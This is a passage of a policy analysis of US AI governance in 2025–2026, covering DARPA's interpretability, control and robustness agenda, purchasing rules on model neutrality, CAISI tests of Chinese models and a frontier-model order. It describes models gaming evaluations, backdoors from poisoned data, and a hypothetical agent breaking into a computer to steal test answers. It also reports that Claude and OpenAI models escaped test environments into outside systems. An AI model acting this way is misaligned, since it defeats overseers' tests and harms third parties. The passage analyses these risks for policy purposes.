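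In the rest of its argument, the Action Plan treats unpredictability as an obstacle to using AI. Biden's officials had made a similar argument, but his 2023 order also counted the evasion of human control as a danger whether or not the government had any use for the model. The Action Plan never mentions a model that deceives its overseers, even though the programming agent would do just as much damage if the Pentagon had no interest in it.

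The plan recommends three actions:

- The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, should lead a technology programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF).
- The forthcoming National AI R&D Strategic Plan, which guides federal research investment, should prioritise "fundamental advancements" in all three subjects.
- Several agencies and universities should organise a hackathon, a short contest in which academics test AI systems for "transparency, effectiveness, use control, and security vulnerabilities".

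None of the three actions has a budget or a deadline. The wording also shifts between the heading and the actions. "Robustness" in the heading becomes "adversarial robustness" in the DARPA programme, a narrower term that covers deliberate attacks but not unusual conditions, such as fog that causes a drone to misread a landmark. In the hackathon, "use control" most naturally means limits on who may use a system and for what, so it concerns misuse.

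### How DARPA defined the three words

The plan does not define interpretability, control or robustness. DARPA defined them in *AI Forge* (June 2026), a report for university researchers on the programme that the plan had requested. The report draws on conversations with the plan's drafters and on a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and chief AI officers from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. Its definitions are therefore good evidence of what the drafters wanted, although the companies and agencies also helped to shape the agenda. DARPA set five research challenges under each term.

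It defines *interpretability* as the science of making the "behavior, decisions, and impacts" of AI systems understandable to people. This covers more than looking inside a model. For example, one of the five challenges is to find the cause of a failure without access to the model's internals. In another, DARPA wants researchers to explain why an agent took a whole sequence of actions, including how it formed its goals, made plans and used its tools. Investigators would need to know the same things about the programming agent.

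DARPA also wants software that produces explanations automatically, because experts can't examine every model by hand. It warns that such explanations may be "fluent but unfaithful". For example, if an agent is asked why it connected to another machine, it might give a convincing explanation about checking the network that has nothing to do with what happened inside the model. DARPA therefore asks for continuous checks on the explanations.

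*AI control* has the broadest definition of the three: "techniques for building AI systems that reliably execute human intent", which is very close to what researchers call alignment. DARPA attributes many AI failures to two problems that alignment researchers study. In *goal misspecification*, the training objective does not capture what people want, as when a company rewards its agent for high marks but wants good code. *Goal misgeneralization* can occur when a model leaves its training conditions, and DARPA describes it as a learned capability that fails in a new situation.

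Alignment researchers usually use the second term for a more worrying failure, in which the model remains capable in the new situation but pursues the wrong goal. For example, if the model could get high marks during training only by writing good code, it might learn to pursue high marks instead of good code. Nobody would notice until it could reach a computer with the answers on it. Its skills would still work then, so a researcher who took DARPA's description literally might look for a drop in performance and miss this case.

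DARPA hopes to build models that recognise their own uncertainty and ask a person for guidance when the stakes are high. This would prevent many mistakes by a model that is trying to do what its operators want, but it would do less to stop an agent that is confident that using stolen answers will raise its score.

Other challenges in the control group don't depend on the model's good behaviour. One is to build secure sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can do. DARPA tells researchers to assume that the agent may be untrustworthy, perhaps because of "internal misalignment" between its learned goals and its operator's intent, which is AI control in the research sense. Another challenge is to correct or pause an agent while it is running. DARPA has thus read the Action Plan's ambiguous phrase "AI control systems" broadly, to cover human control, AI control research and much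 of alignment.

In the last control challenge, DARPA warns that capable agents can "game" an evaluation if they learn they are in one. It asks for tests that change over time and look for "deception and goal drift". Neither NIST's 2023 framework nor the text of the Action Plan discusses this problem.

*Adversarial robustness* is a system's ability to keep its integrity and performance under attack from "a thinking adversary". The attacker might slip a few manipulated files into a huge set of training data to create a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only in particular circumstances. DARPA considers it probably impossible to guarantee that all the data is clean, so it wants models that remain safe even when some of their training data is bad. The attacker might also be another AI system that probes for weaknesses thousands of times a second.

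The defence purpose most clearly affects the agenda's challenge on continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data after deployment. An enemy could feed such a model misleading data until its behaviour changed. DARPA nevertheless "takes the position" that the operational benefits outweigh the risks, because retraining a model from accumulated data is often too slow during a conflict. A civilian programme might first have asked whether a model in a sensitive job should keep learning after deployment.

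### Which alignment problems are left out

| Problem | Where DARPA's first agenda addresses it |
|---|---|
| The training objective does not capture what people want | Control: steerability |
| A capable model pursues the wrong goal in a new situation | Control: steerability, though the description fits a loss of capability better |
| A model with bad goals is already in use | Control: sandboxes and intervention while it runs |
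| The model behaves differently when it detects a test | Control: evaluation |
| The model's work is too advanced for people to judge | Interpretability: evaluating AI in science |
| An attacker plants a hidden behaviour | Robustness: compromised training data |
| Several agents jointly ignore their instructions | Robustness, but mainly for agents that an adversary has subverted |
| People give the model the wrong goals | Not addressed |

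The agenda is least complete on groups of agents. DARPA asks for protocols that still work when some members of a group are untrustworthy, but it assumes an enemy has taken them over. If ten agents shared the stolen answers on their own initiative, no enemy would be involved. Some of the same protocols might help in that case, and so might the sandboxes.

DARPA's report does not address how to choose an AI system's goals. DARPA mostly measures success against "operator intent". By that standard, a targeting system works if it carries out a commander's order for an unlawful strike exactly as he intended. The developer, the commander and the government's lawyers might all want different things from the system, and none of the fifteen challenges covers how it should respond to such a conflict. The report ends with the hope of AI "aligned with our national security interests", and seems to assume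 that people already agree on what those interests are.

This omission is easy to defend in a DARPA programme. Armed forces already have a chain of command and the law of war, and the choice of national goals belongs to elected politicians rather than computer scientists. Research on making systems follow instructions is useful whichever goals they choose, because a system that doesn't follow instructions can't reliably serve any of them. The defence is weaker for the Action Plan as a whole, which also covers AI in schools, hospitals and courts. The plan does take a position on values in its passages on ideological bias, but these mostly concern the answers a model gives rather than the goals an agent should pursue.

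### The plan's other dangers

The 2025 AI Action Plan promises in its introduction to "prevent" malicious actors from misusing or stealing AI, and to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks". Like the first promise, most of the plan's other items on risk are about what an enemy or a criminal might do.

In the item on evaluating frontier models, for example, the White House expects that the most powerful systems may soon pose new risks in cyber attacks, in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and through "novel security vulnerabilities". CAISI is to work with developers to test for these risks. The White House reasons that because American models are the most advanced, foreign adversaries will soon have models with the same dangers. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, put this section first among the recommendations that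 the Institute for Law & AI welcomed, but cautioned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out.

Biden's 2024 memorandum also directed AISI to test for "system autonomy", which the Action Plan's list omits. The plan calls for CAISI to look for "backdoors and other malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' AI systems. If an American model had learned a hidden behaviour in training, an evaluator would have to treat it as a security vulnerability or leave it to DARPA's researchers.

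A separate item covers evaluations as a way to measure reliability and performance. NIST is to publish guidelines so that agencies can run their own tests, and CAISI is to bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year. The item also suggests that regulators "explore" using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. If they did, a company could face legal consequences for a bad result, which the plan's research item does not provide for.

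In the plan, "secure-by-design" AI means systems built to withstand attacks such as data poisoning. The intelligence agencies are to publish a standard on AI assurance, and the Pentagon is to keep refining its guidance on responsible AI. For critical infrastructure, such as power grids, the plan calls for systems "instrumented to detect performance shifts". This would catch a model whose accuracy had dropped after an attack. The programming agent's performance rose instead, and staff are less likely to investigate a sudden improvement.

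The item on incident response addresses the possibility that AI systems will fail and disrupt important services. It recommends adding AI to the government's existing procedures for cyber incidents and having agencies' security chiefs consult their chief AI officers. Whether this would help with the break-in depends on who noticed it. The organisation that lost its data would see an ordinary hack and look for a person responsible, while the agent's owner would see that the agent had earned full marks. The revised procedures would be useful if they prompted investigators to consider that no person had ordered the attack.

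The plan is strictest about biosecurity. Every institution that receives federal research funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and similar material from suppliers that screen both the genetic sequences and the customers. The White House wants "enforcement mechanisms" rather than reliance on "voluntary attestation". Screening works even if a model has already given a terrorist good instructions, because the terrorist still needs the material. But the requirement applies to laboratories and their suppliers, while AI developers take part in the frontier evaluations as partners.

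### From recommendation to research programme

DARPA published its agenda more than ten months after the plan. Some of the plan's deregulatory items moved faster. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, the White House asked the public in September 2025 which federal rules were holding AI back, in December Trump signed an order on challenging state AI policies, and in January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge them. This difference is only weak evidence of priorities, because designing a research programme takes longer than setting up a legal task force. DARPA also held its workshop in January 2026.

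In its June 2026 request for information, DARPA described projects lasting up to a year and costing between $750,000 and $3 million, or sometimes more. It received nearly 130 responses. The programme page, DARPA's *AI Forge*, presents them as proof of "urgent, nationwide demand", but the number may partly reflect universities' usual interest in new grants.

The first round had tighter terms. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a guide from the company that runs the programme's website, gives a limit of $1.5 million per project, including salaries and overheads but not computing costs. Each university could submit one proposal on one challenge. The results should carry a permissive open-source licence, so a civilian agency or an AI company could use a method DARPA had paid for. In late August 2026, the site listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects.

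DARPA expected to make "several" awards at a time. Even twenty awards of the maximum size would total $30 million, excluding computing costs. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported on a sum more than 160 times as large for using AI in science, at a time when total federal research funding was due to fall in 2027. The two sums pay for different things, and DARPA is not the only agency that can fund interpretability.

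DARPA had promised to update its agenda every six months. By autumn 2026, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* showed a second version with nine challenges instead of fifteen and "AI assurance" as a fourth subject. Under assurance, researchers would check scientific results that exceed human expertise and keep testing whether a system still deserves trust as conditions change. The challenges on control now focused more on the risk of losing it. Their overall question was whether people can "maintain effective authority over agents" as AI becomes more capable, and one challenge was to control AI that carries out research and experiments by itself. According to the site, a schedule for the next round would follow on October 23.

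The R&D Strategic Plan progressed more slowly. In April 2025, the federal office that coordinates computing research asked for ideas on updating it. NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to* (2025) records that the office would also consider comments submitted for the Action Plan. On August 20, 2026, Stan wrote in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the White House science office "still owes an AI plan", which may well mean the R&D Strategic Plan.

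In July 2026 Kratsios published a report on American science, with an annexed memorandum on research priorities for the 2028 budget. The White House's announcement, *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery*, prominently features the Genesis Mission, an initiative to double the productivity of American research through AI. It mentions "AI-enabled verification infrastructure" for science, but not interpretability, control or robustness. Announcements leave out a lot, so these subjects could still get funding.

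### Was the item substantial or thin?

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* placed the call for "major investment" in interpretability, control and robustness "at the heart" of the plan. This overstates the importance of one item out of 30 that specifies no funding amount. The advocacy group was more justified in treating the item as a serious attempt to examine the inner workings of AI systems, as DARPA's detailed agenda later showed.

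The Federation of American Scientists also welcomed the research agenda and saw its own earlier proposals in it. But the White House did not adopt its proposal that the government favour interpretable models when buying AI, especially for high-stakes uses. Such a preference could give companies a commercial reason to make their models easier to understand, whereas DARPA can only offer them research results and hope that they invest. However, purchasing officers would need a way to tell which of two models is more interpretable. DARPA's report describes many current interpretability methods as showing only correlations, and finds that the methods don't scale to larger models. It may make sense to fund better methods first, as long as someone revisits the purchasing rules once those methods exist.

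The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, listed "Interpretability and Model Behavior" among the "high-stakes gaps" that the government's plan overlooks in its commentary *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Taken literally, this is wrong, since the plan's item on interpretability opens by stating that people understand the inner workings of frontier models poorly. The commentary makes more sense as a call for "more proactive federal involvement" than a research programme provides. The plan doesn't require developers to understand a model before releasing it, or to use any method that DARPA's researchers discover.

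Insurance Journal's *'AI Action Plan' Does Not Address AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence* (2025) objected that more advanced systems will be even harder to explain than today's. The plan discusses neither artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, nor superintelligence. DARPA's agenda partly addresses the objection by aiming to lay the groundwork for human control over "future, more capable AI systems". But a university team with twelve months and $1.5 million will struggle to test whether its method would work on those future systems.

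Some people who care about alignment were more enthusiastic about DARPA's programme. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the programme's work "a crucial step" towards getting alignment research into government and military systems, although DARPA classes most of that research as "control".

Interpretability, control and robustness have attracted less attention in Congress. *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan* (Lima-Strong, 2026) highlighted exchanges from Kratsios's January 2026 testimony about state AI laws, foreign regulation, government stakes in technology companies and the chatbot Grok, but none about how to understand or control a model. However, journalists tend to highlight disputes, and Americans for Responsible Innovation counted many of the plan's provisions as part of an emerging bipartisan consensus.

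## What values does the government ask of the models it buys?

DARPA's research agenda leaves the choice of an AI system's goals to its operators. Trump made part of that choice himself in Executive Order 14319, issued on July 23, 2025, the same day the White House released the Action Plan. The order limits which large language models (LLMs) agencies may buy, based on the kind of answers the models give.

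### Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality

The executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) contains two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, applies when a user wants facts or analysis. A model must answer truthfully, prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

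The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan tools that do not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily see them. A model can therefore write a partisan speech for a speechwriter who asks for one. A developer could apparently also build in a political judgment if users could readily see it, but the resulting model would be hard to call nonpartisan.

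The rule for companies covers only bias they encode "intentionally", which leaves out a lot of bias. The Gold Report's *The Surprising Way China's Censorship Is Shaping American AI* describes a *Nature* study of two Claude models and two OpenAI systems. Their answers to politically sensitive questions were far more likely to match Beijing's position in Chinese than in English. Researchers attribute this to the large share of Chinese text online that comes from state-run sources. If they are right, no developer encoded the slant on purpose, so the rule for companies does not apply. The rule for models might apply, depending on whether a model can "manipulate" an answer without anyone intending it. Alignment researchers would worry about the slant whether or not either rule applies, because they mostly study unintended behaviour.

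Trump gave three examples of the problem. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers when asked for images of them. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but did so for other groups. A third answered that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

The order blames the first case on training that put DEI ahead of accuracy. The case could also be an ordinary alignment failure, in which the model applied a value the company chose in a way the company didn't want. For example, the company may have trained the model to vary the people in its pictures with doctors and lawyers in mind, and the model then did the same with Vikings.

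Two of the three examples involve pictures, but the order binds agencies only when they buy LLMs, which it defines by their "natural-language responses", so agencies have more freedom when buying image generators.

The order also states that US policy is to promote "trustworthy AI", building on Trump's 2020 order on the subject. NIST's framework had made fairness part of trustworthiness, but this order uses the word to introduce a rule that treats some efforts to manage bias as the problem.

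### What vendors must disclose

The budget office took 141 days to turn the principles into purchasing rules, 21 days longer than it was allowed. On December 11, 2025, its director sent agencies memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It restates both principles almost word for word but omits "such as DEI", so its version of neutrality doesn't mention a specific ideology. The order still mentions DEI, but a purchasing officer who copied the memorandum's wording into a contract would be using the more even-handed text.

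M-26-04 applies to any LLM an agency buys, however the agency plans to use it. It exempts AI that a contractor happens to use for its own paperwork. It also exempts national security systems, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply the rules there too. Agencies do not have to apply the rules to models they get under a free, open-source licence, but they should still check "the alignment of such models" with the principles. "Alignment" means the same here as in the Action Plan's passage on Chinese models.

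| Agencies must ask vendors for | Agencies may also ask for |
|---|---|
| An acceptable use policy | System prompts (standing instructions to the model) and the kinds of output that filters block |
| Model, system or data cards, which summarise training, risks and test scores | Training steps that affect accuracy; any training abroad; changes made to satisfy a foreign government |
| Tutorials or guides for users | Results and methods of the vendor's bias tests |
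| A way for users to report outputs that violate the principles | Tools for customising the model or citing sources; changes that a reseller made |

The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reported that vendors must measure and disclose political bias. That overstates the rule, which lets each agency decide whether it needs bias tests.

OMB did not set a test or pass mark for neutrality. Agency staff read the vendor's documents and judge whether the model complies. They can take the model's purpose into account. Vought suggested, for example, that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. After the purchase, most of the evidence will come from users. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to set up a way for staff to report answers that violate the principles.

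A vendor that breaks the rules can lose the contract. Vought told agencies to make the relevant requirements "material to eligibility and payment", which helps them terminate for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the order, the vendor first gets a reasonable period to fix the problem, and if the agency then terminates, the vendor pays for decommissioning the model. New solicitations had to include terms on the principles immediately. Where practicable, agencies should add them to existing contracts before using an option to extend. The memorandum expires on December 11, 2027, unless OMB decides otherwise.

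Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* treats the requirements mainly as a disclosure regime. Hickok (2026), writing for Lawfare, objected that the regime lets vendors evaluate themselves and does little about existing contracts. The first objection looks right, and the required disclosures cover less than the order suggests. The order lists the system prompt first among the documents a vendor could disclose, but OMB made it optional. A vendor could use a hidden system prompt to make its model favour one party and still hand over all four required items without revealing that instruction.

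### One prompt under both principles

Suppose an analyst at the Labor Department asks a model why equally qualified job applicants of different races get different numbers of interviews. Suppose also that most studies find such a gap, but researchers disagree about its cause. Some attribute it to employers' unconscious bias, and others to employers' guesses about what the application leaves out.

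A truth-seeking model would describe the gap, give both explanations and say that the evidence does not settle the matter. It would have to mention unconscious bias, because leaving it out would misreport the research. But the order's opening section describes DEI as including the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism, and the second principle calls DEI a dogma. Under a literal reading of the order, the truthful answer would also count as ideological. A developer nervous about a contract could train the model to avoid the term, and the analyst would get a summary with no sign that half the debate was missing.

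A more sensible reading avoids the conflict. A model can report that some researchers hold a theory without manipulating its answer in the theory's favour, and the list of concepts is in the statement of purpose, not in the principle. The exception for prompted judgments helps less than it seems to, because the analyst asked for causes rather than a particular point of view.

The case is harder when the evidence favours one explanation. Truth-seeking would then require the model's answer to state this, and people who reject that explanation would probably see the answer as partisan. Neither the order nor M-26-04 ranks the principles, so the agency would have to decide which takes priority.

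### Testing Chinese models for "alignment"

The Action Plan has a short item called "Ensure that Frontier AI Protects Free Speech and American Values", which makes three recommendations. The order put the one on procurement into effect.

The government has instructed NIST to remove misinformation and other subjects from its risk framework. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation, so NIST has nothing to delete on that subject.

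The other item is for CAISI to study frontier models from China "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". It includes no similar study of American models. The work had already begun. Two weeks before the plan came out, Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025) reported that the State and Commerce departments were putting standard questions to Chinese models in Chinese and English.

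CAISI published its first results on September 30, 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). The security news site iHLS reported that the political part consisted of 190 questions on Chinese history and politics. The DeepSeek models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

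The underlying rates are less dramatic than the ratio. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* puts the share of slanted answers from DeepSeek V3.1 at 5 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, against 2 to 3 per cent for the American models. DeepSeek's rate is therefore roughly twice the American rate in English and at least four times the American rate in Chinese. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* took the results to mean that the slant was built into the models rather than specific to a language, but these figures suggest that language matters a good deal.

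The next evaluation showed an even wider difference between languages. In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and gave it a "CCP alignment score". This is the average percentage of the party's talking points that a model agrees with when asked a question on the list. Kimi scored about 26 per cent in Chinese, about the same as DeepSeek's R1-0528, but only 7 per cent in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions, so these scores are not directly comparable with those from September.

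CAISI presents the alignment score as a measure of censorship, but a heavily censored model could presumably get a low score by refusing every question, because it would then repeat no talking points. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* cites a 2026 study in *PNAS Nexus* that put 145 politically sensitive questions to nine models. The Chinese models refused between 30 and 60 per cent of the time, and the Western ones at most 3 per cent.

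Three later CAISI evaluations give no results on party narratives. In May, CAISI (2026) reported on the abilities and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) added security and safeguards, and in July *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report with UK AISI, covered only hacking. It is therefore hard to accept the claim in Just Security that CAISI has found the alignment "deepening with every new Chinese model", especially since Kimi K2 Thinking only matched an older DeepSeek model on this measure in Chinese.

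Other tests have given more mixed results. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, put hundreds of questions to Chinese, American and other models for the testing company Vals AI. When he asked the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights, it answered "Yes" and described extensive documentation. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, described a DeepSeek model that denied there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps. A model that researchers had derived from it acknowledged the evidence. CAISI's score for an original model may therefore be a poor guide to a modified copy. If an agency downloaded such a copy under a free licence, M-26-04 would call only for due diligence by the agency.

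### The equity aims of the 2023 order

Biden's 2023 order also addressed how AI should behave. It warned of discrimination in hiring, housing and healthcare, and told red teams to look for discriminatory outputs. OMB's 2024 rules then required agencies to test for significant disparities between groups when AI affected people's rights.

Both presidents objected to discrimination, and Trump's order lists "discrimination on the basis of race or sex" as part of DEI. Under Biden, unequal results were a warning sign that officials should investigate and perhaps correct, whereas under Trump such a correction may itself count as a distortion.

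A model that rates job applications might give one group lower ratings on average, and its developer might adjust it until the averages match. The 2024 rules would count this as reducing a disparity, but an official applying the 2025 order might call it an ideological judgment that the developer encoded on purpose. Both administrations should approve if the model had been underrating good candidates, because the adjustment also made it more accurate. They would disagree if the original ratings had been accurate.

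Biden's equity rules for agencies mostly concerned decisions about people, whereas Trump's principles cover what a model says on any subject. The principles could therefore apply to an inaccurate picture of a Viking that affects nobody's job, while the equity rules could apply to a scoring model that discriminates without expressing an opinion.

Researchers would say both policies try to specify what a model should be aligned with. Neither does much to ensure that the model follows those values when it acts. The agent that broke into another organisation's computer to pass its programming test could still have answered questions about Chinese history accurately and neutrally.

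### Can a buyer demand neutrality?

One objection is that nobody can measure neutrality. M-26-04 suggests testing "prompt pairs", for example by asking for poems that praise a politician from each party and comparing the results. This works when the two requests deserve equal treatment, but not on questions of fact. A model that gave equal space to the Tiananmen Square massacre and to its denial would be balanced but wrong. CAISI avoided this problem by counting inaccurate or misleading narratives, so it mostly tested for truth.

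A tester has to choose a starting point for judging answers to questions of value. Ozerov states his, counting an answer as leaning pro-China if, among other things, it describes the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". Federal buyers have no agreed starting point for disputes between Americans. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that officials could use vague language about ideology to suppress valid ethical safeguards or exclude particular developers.

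Supporters of the policy can reply that an agency does not need to score a model's neutrality if it can see how the developer shaped the answers. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepted that better disclosure could help the public understand and trust AI. That is a good argument for disclosing system prompts and bias tests, which OMB left optional. For the public to benefit, it would also have to see the documents, but M-26-04 only requires agencies to request them.

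A second objection concerns free speech. The Action Plan promises that government policy will not interfere with expression, but *Trump's AI strategy trades guardrails for growth in race against China* argues that the procurement rule could. If a company's choices about its model's answers are a form of speech, the threat of losing federal contracts puts pressure on that speech and, in the worst case, compels it.

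Trump's order says the government "should be hesitant to regulate" models in the private marketplace but has an obligation not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. Any buyer may set terms for a product, and this defence is strong when a company can supply the government with a separate version. M-26-04 helps by recognising customised system instructions as a control vendors can offer. The defence is weaker if the company has to retrain the one model it sells to everybody, because the government's terms would then also shape what the public gets.

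The order restricts which models agencies buy, while the plan recommends contracting only with developers "who ensure that their systems are objective", a condition that could also cover products the government never buys. Officials have also talked as if they want a wider effect. In Nextgov's *White House unveils AI action plan targeting regulation and 'ideological bias'* (2025), Kratsios linked the purchasing rule to getting "all Americans" to adopt AI. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes Trump urging "all American companies" to reject "poisonous Marxism in our technology". The Gold Report wrote in August 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission was considering a rule requiring AI companies to disclose political or ideological bias in their products. Such a rule would only require disclosure, but it would apply in the private marketplace,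 which Trump had said the government should be hesitant to regulate.

The last objection is that a state should not choose a model's values at all. According to The Washington Times (2025), a 2023 Chinese directive requires domestic AI companies to teach their models "core socialist values". Comparing Trump's order to this directive is unfair in important ways. The directive applies to the companies' models generally and requires support for one party's doctrine. Trump's order applies to federal purchases, calls for truthfulness and lets users request partisan material.

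But Trump did name a doctrine he wanted kept out, and all three of his examples involve the same side of American politics. OMB's shorter wording is easier to defend because, as written, it would also rule out a model that slanted its answers in the President's favour. Agencies might not enforce it against such a model, though, since the officials who judge compliance work for him.

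## Which dangers do the 2026 frontier-model order and accord name?

Trump's 2025 purchasing rules concern the answers a model gives. His June 2026 order concerns what the most capable models can do to other people's computers. The accord he signed with six companies that September also covers what a model might do without being asked.

### How a model becomes a "covered frontier model"

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), opens by praising the AI industry and condemning "overly burdensome regulation". It then acknowledges that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". These are threats from outside. The order calls for the government and companies to harden their computer systems, and for American technology to be protected from theft by adversaries.

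The order uses the word "security" many times but never uses "safety", "trustworthy", "alignment" or "control". "Responsible" appears once, to describe how the country should adopt AI. "Trusted" describes the companies that get a powerful model early, and the order does not address whether the model itself deserves trust.

Section 3 gave three agencies 60 days, until August 1, to set up a way of reviewing models: the Treasury, the NSA and Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. Their first job was to develop a classified benchmark to measure models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

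The three bodies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A company can use it to ask whether a model it is building would be covered. If so, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model next. The order gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role and does not mention CAISI, the department's testing centre.

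Under the order, a company can give officials access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, an NPR report carried by Prairie Public, instead describes the period as the 30 days before public release. If a company planned to give a model to a few banks on September 1 and to the public on October 1, officials could start work on August 2, 60 days before public release. Because 30 days is a maximum, a company that gave officials access for two days would also be taking part.

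Biden's reporting duty depended on computing power, which anyone could calculate but which was a poor measure of danger. A benchmark measures the dangerous skill itself, so a small, efficient model with that skill is still covered. But outsiders can't see or challenge the threshold the NSA has set. The Congressional Research Service warned that the scheme could miss risks if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow or if the review was too short.

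The scheme would also miss part of what went wrong with the agent that broke into another organisation's computer to pass its programming test. If the break-in took skill, the underlying model would probably score well on the benchmark and might be covered. But if the other computer had no password, a model with mediocre cyber skills could have done the same and scored well below the threshold. Like the tests in Biden's 2024 memorandum, the benchmark would also measure only whether a model can attack, not whether it would do so unprompted.

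Section 4 of the order mentions AI agents only as tools for crime. It tells the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who "utilizes AI" to break into a computer, including by "employing AI agents". A prosecutor would struggle to identify a suspect in the case of the programming agent, because nobody employed it to break in.

The order treats AI models' cyber skill as useful for defence as well as dangerous. CISA must make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A clearinghouse led by the Treasury is to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse.

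### Safety, security and the bar on licensing

The Congressional Research Service sees the order as continuing "an apparent shift" from AI safety to AI security, and its example of security is protecting AI from cyber attacks. This describes only part of the order, because most of section 2 protects government networks, hospitals and banks from attackers who use AI. Under Biden's 2024 memorandum, that protection would have counted as safety, since the definition there included malicious use. The order omits the other dangers in that definition, which were failures, accidents and unintended behaviour.

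White House staff were aware of those problems. Trump's national security memorandum, NSPM-11, followed within days and requires the systems that national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The order does not ask developers to meet that standard.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This stops officials from citing section 3 as their authority for a licence, but doesn't affect any powers they have under other laws. It is therefore narrower than a ban on licensing, though people often describe it as one. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer that knows this might reasonably wonder how voluntary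 the review is.

### From 90 days to 30

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it was limiting the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit software flaws. NPR reported that this "set off alarm bells" in Washington and Silicon Valley, and that powerful new models led the White House to back some safety measures after a long effort to minimise regulation.

An earlier version of the order would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Trump was due to sign the order in May, but the White House cancelled the signing, and he said he was worried about holding American companies back in a race with China. The version he signed in June cut the period to 30 days. A month may be plenty of time to run a fixed set of tests, but it leaves less room to find behaviour that nobody thought to test for, though the order doesn't require officials to look for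 that.

The order doesn't name Mythos, and NPR's account of what moved the White House is a reporter's judgement. But the order closely fits that account. Anthropic had held back Mythos because of its cyber skills, and the order singles out models with such skills and arranges for a limited early release. If the model that frightened officials had been unusually good at designing pathogens or lying to its testers, they might well have written a different order.

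### The incidents before the accord

Over the summer, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, which all later signed the accord, disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

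Business Standard reports that OpenAI's models escaped from isolated environments during cybersecurity tests, got onto the internet and reached outside systems. The programming agent's break-in is a simpler version of the same problem.

In these cases the models went beyond what researchers intended. Section 4 of the June order does little to address such behavior because it targets criminals who use AI.

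### The accord, clause by clause

On September 29, Trump and the six companies signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. "Super Intelligence" here means AI, and Trump ordered agencies to adopt the term that same day.

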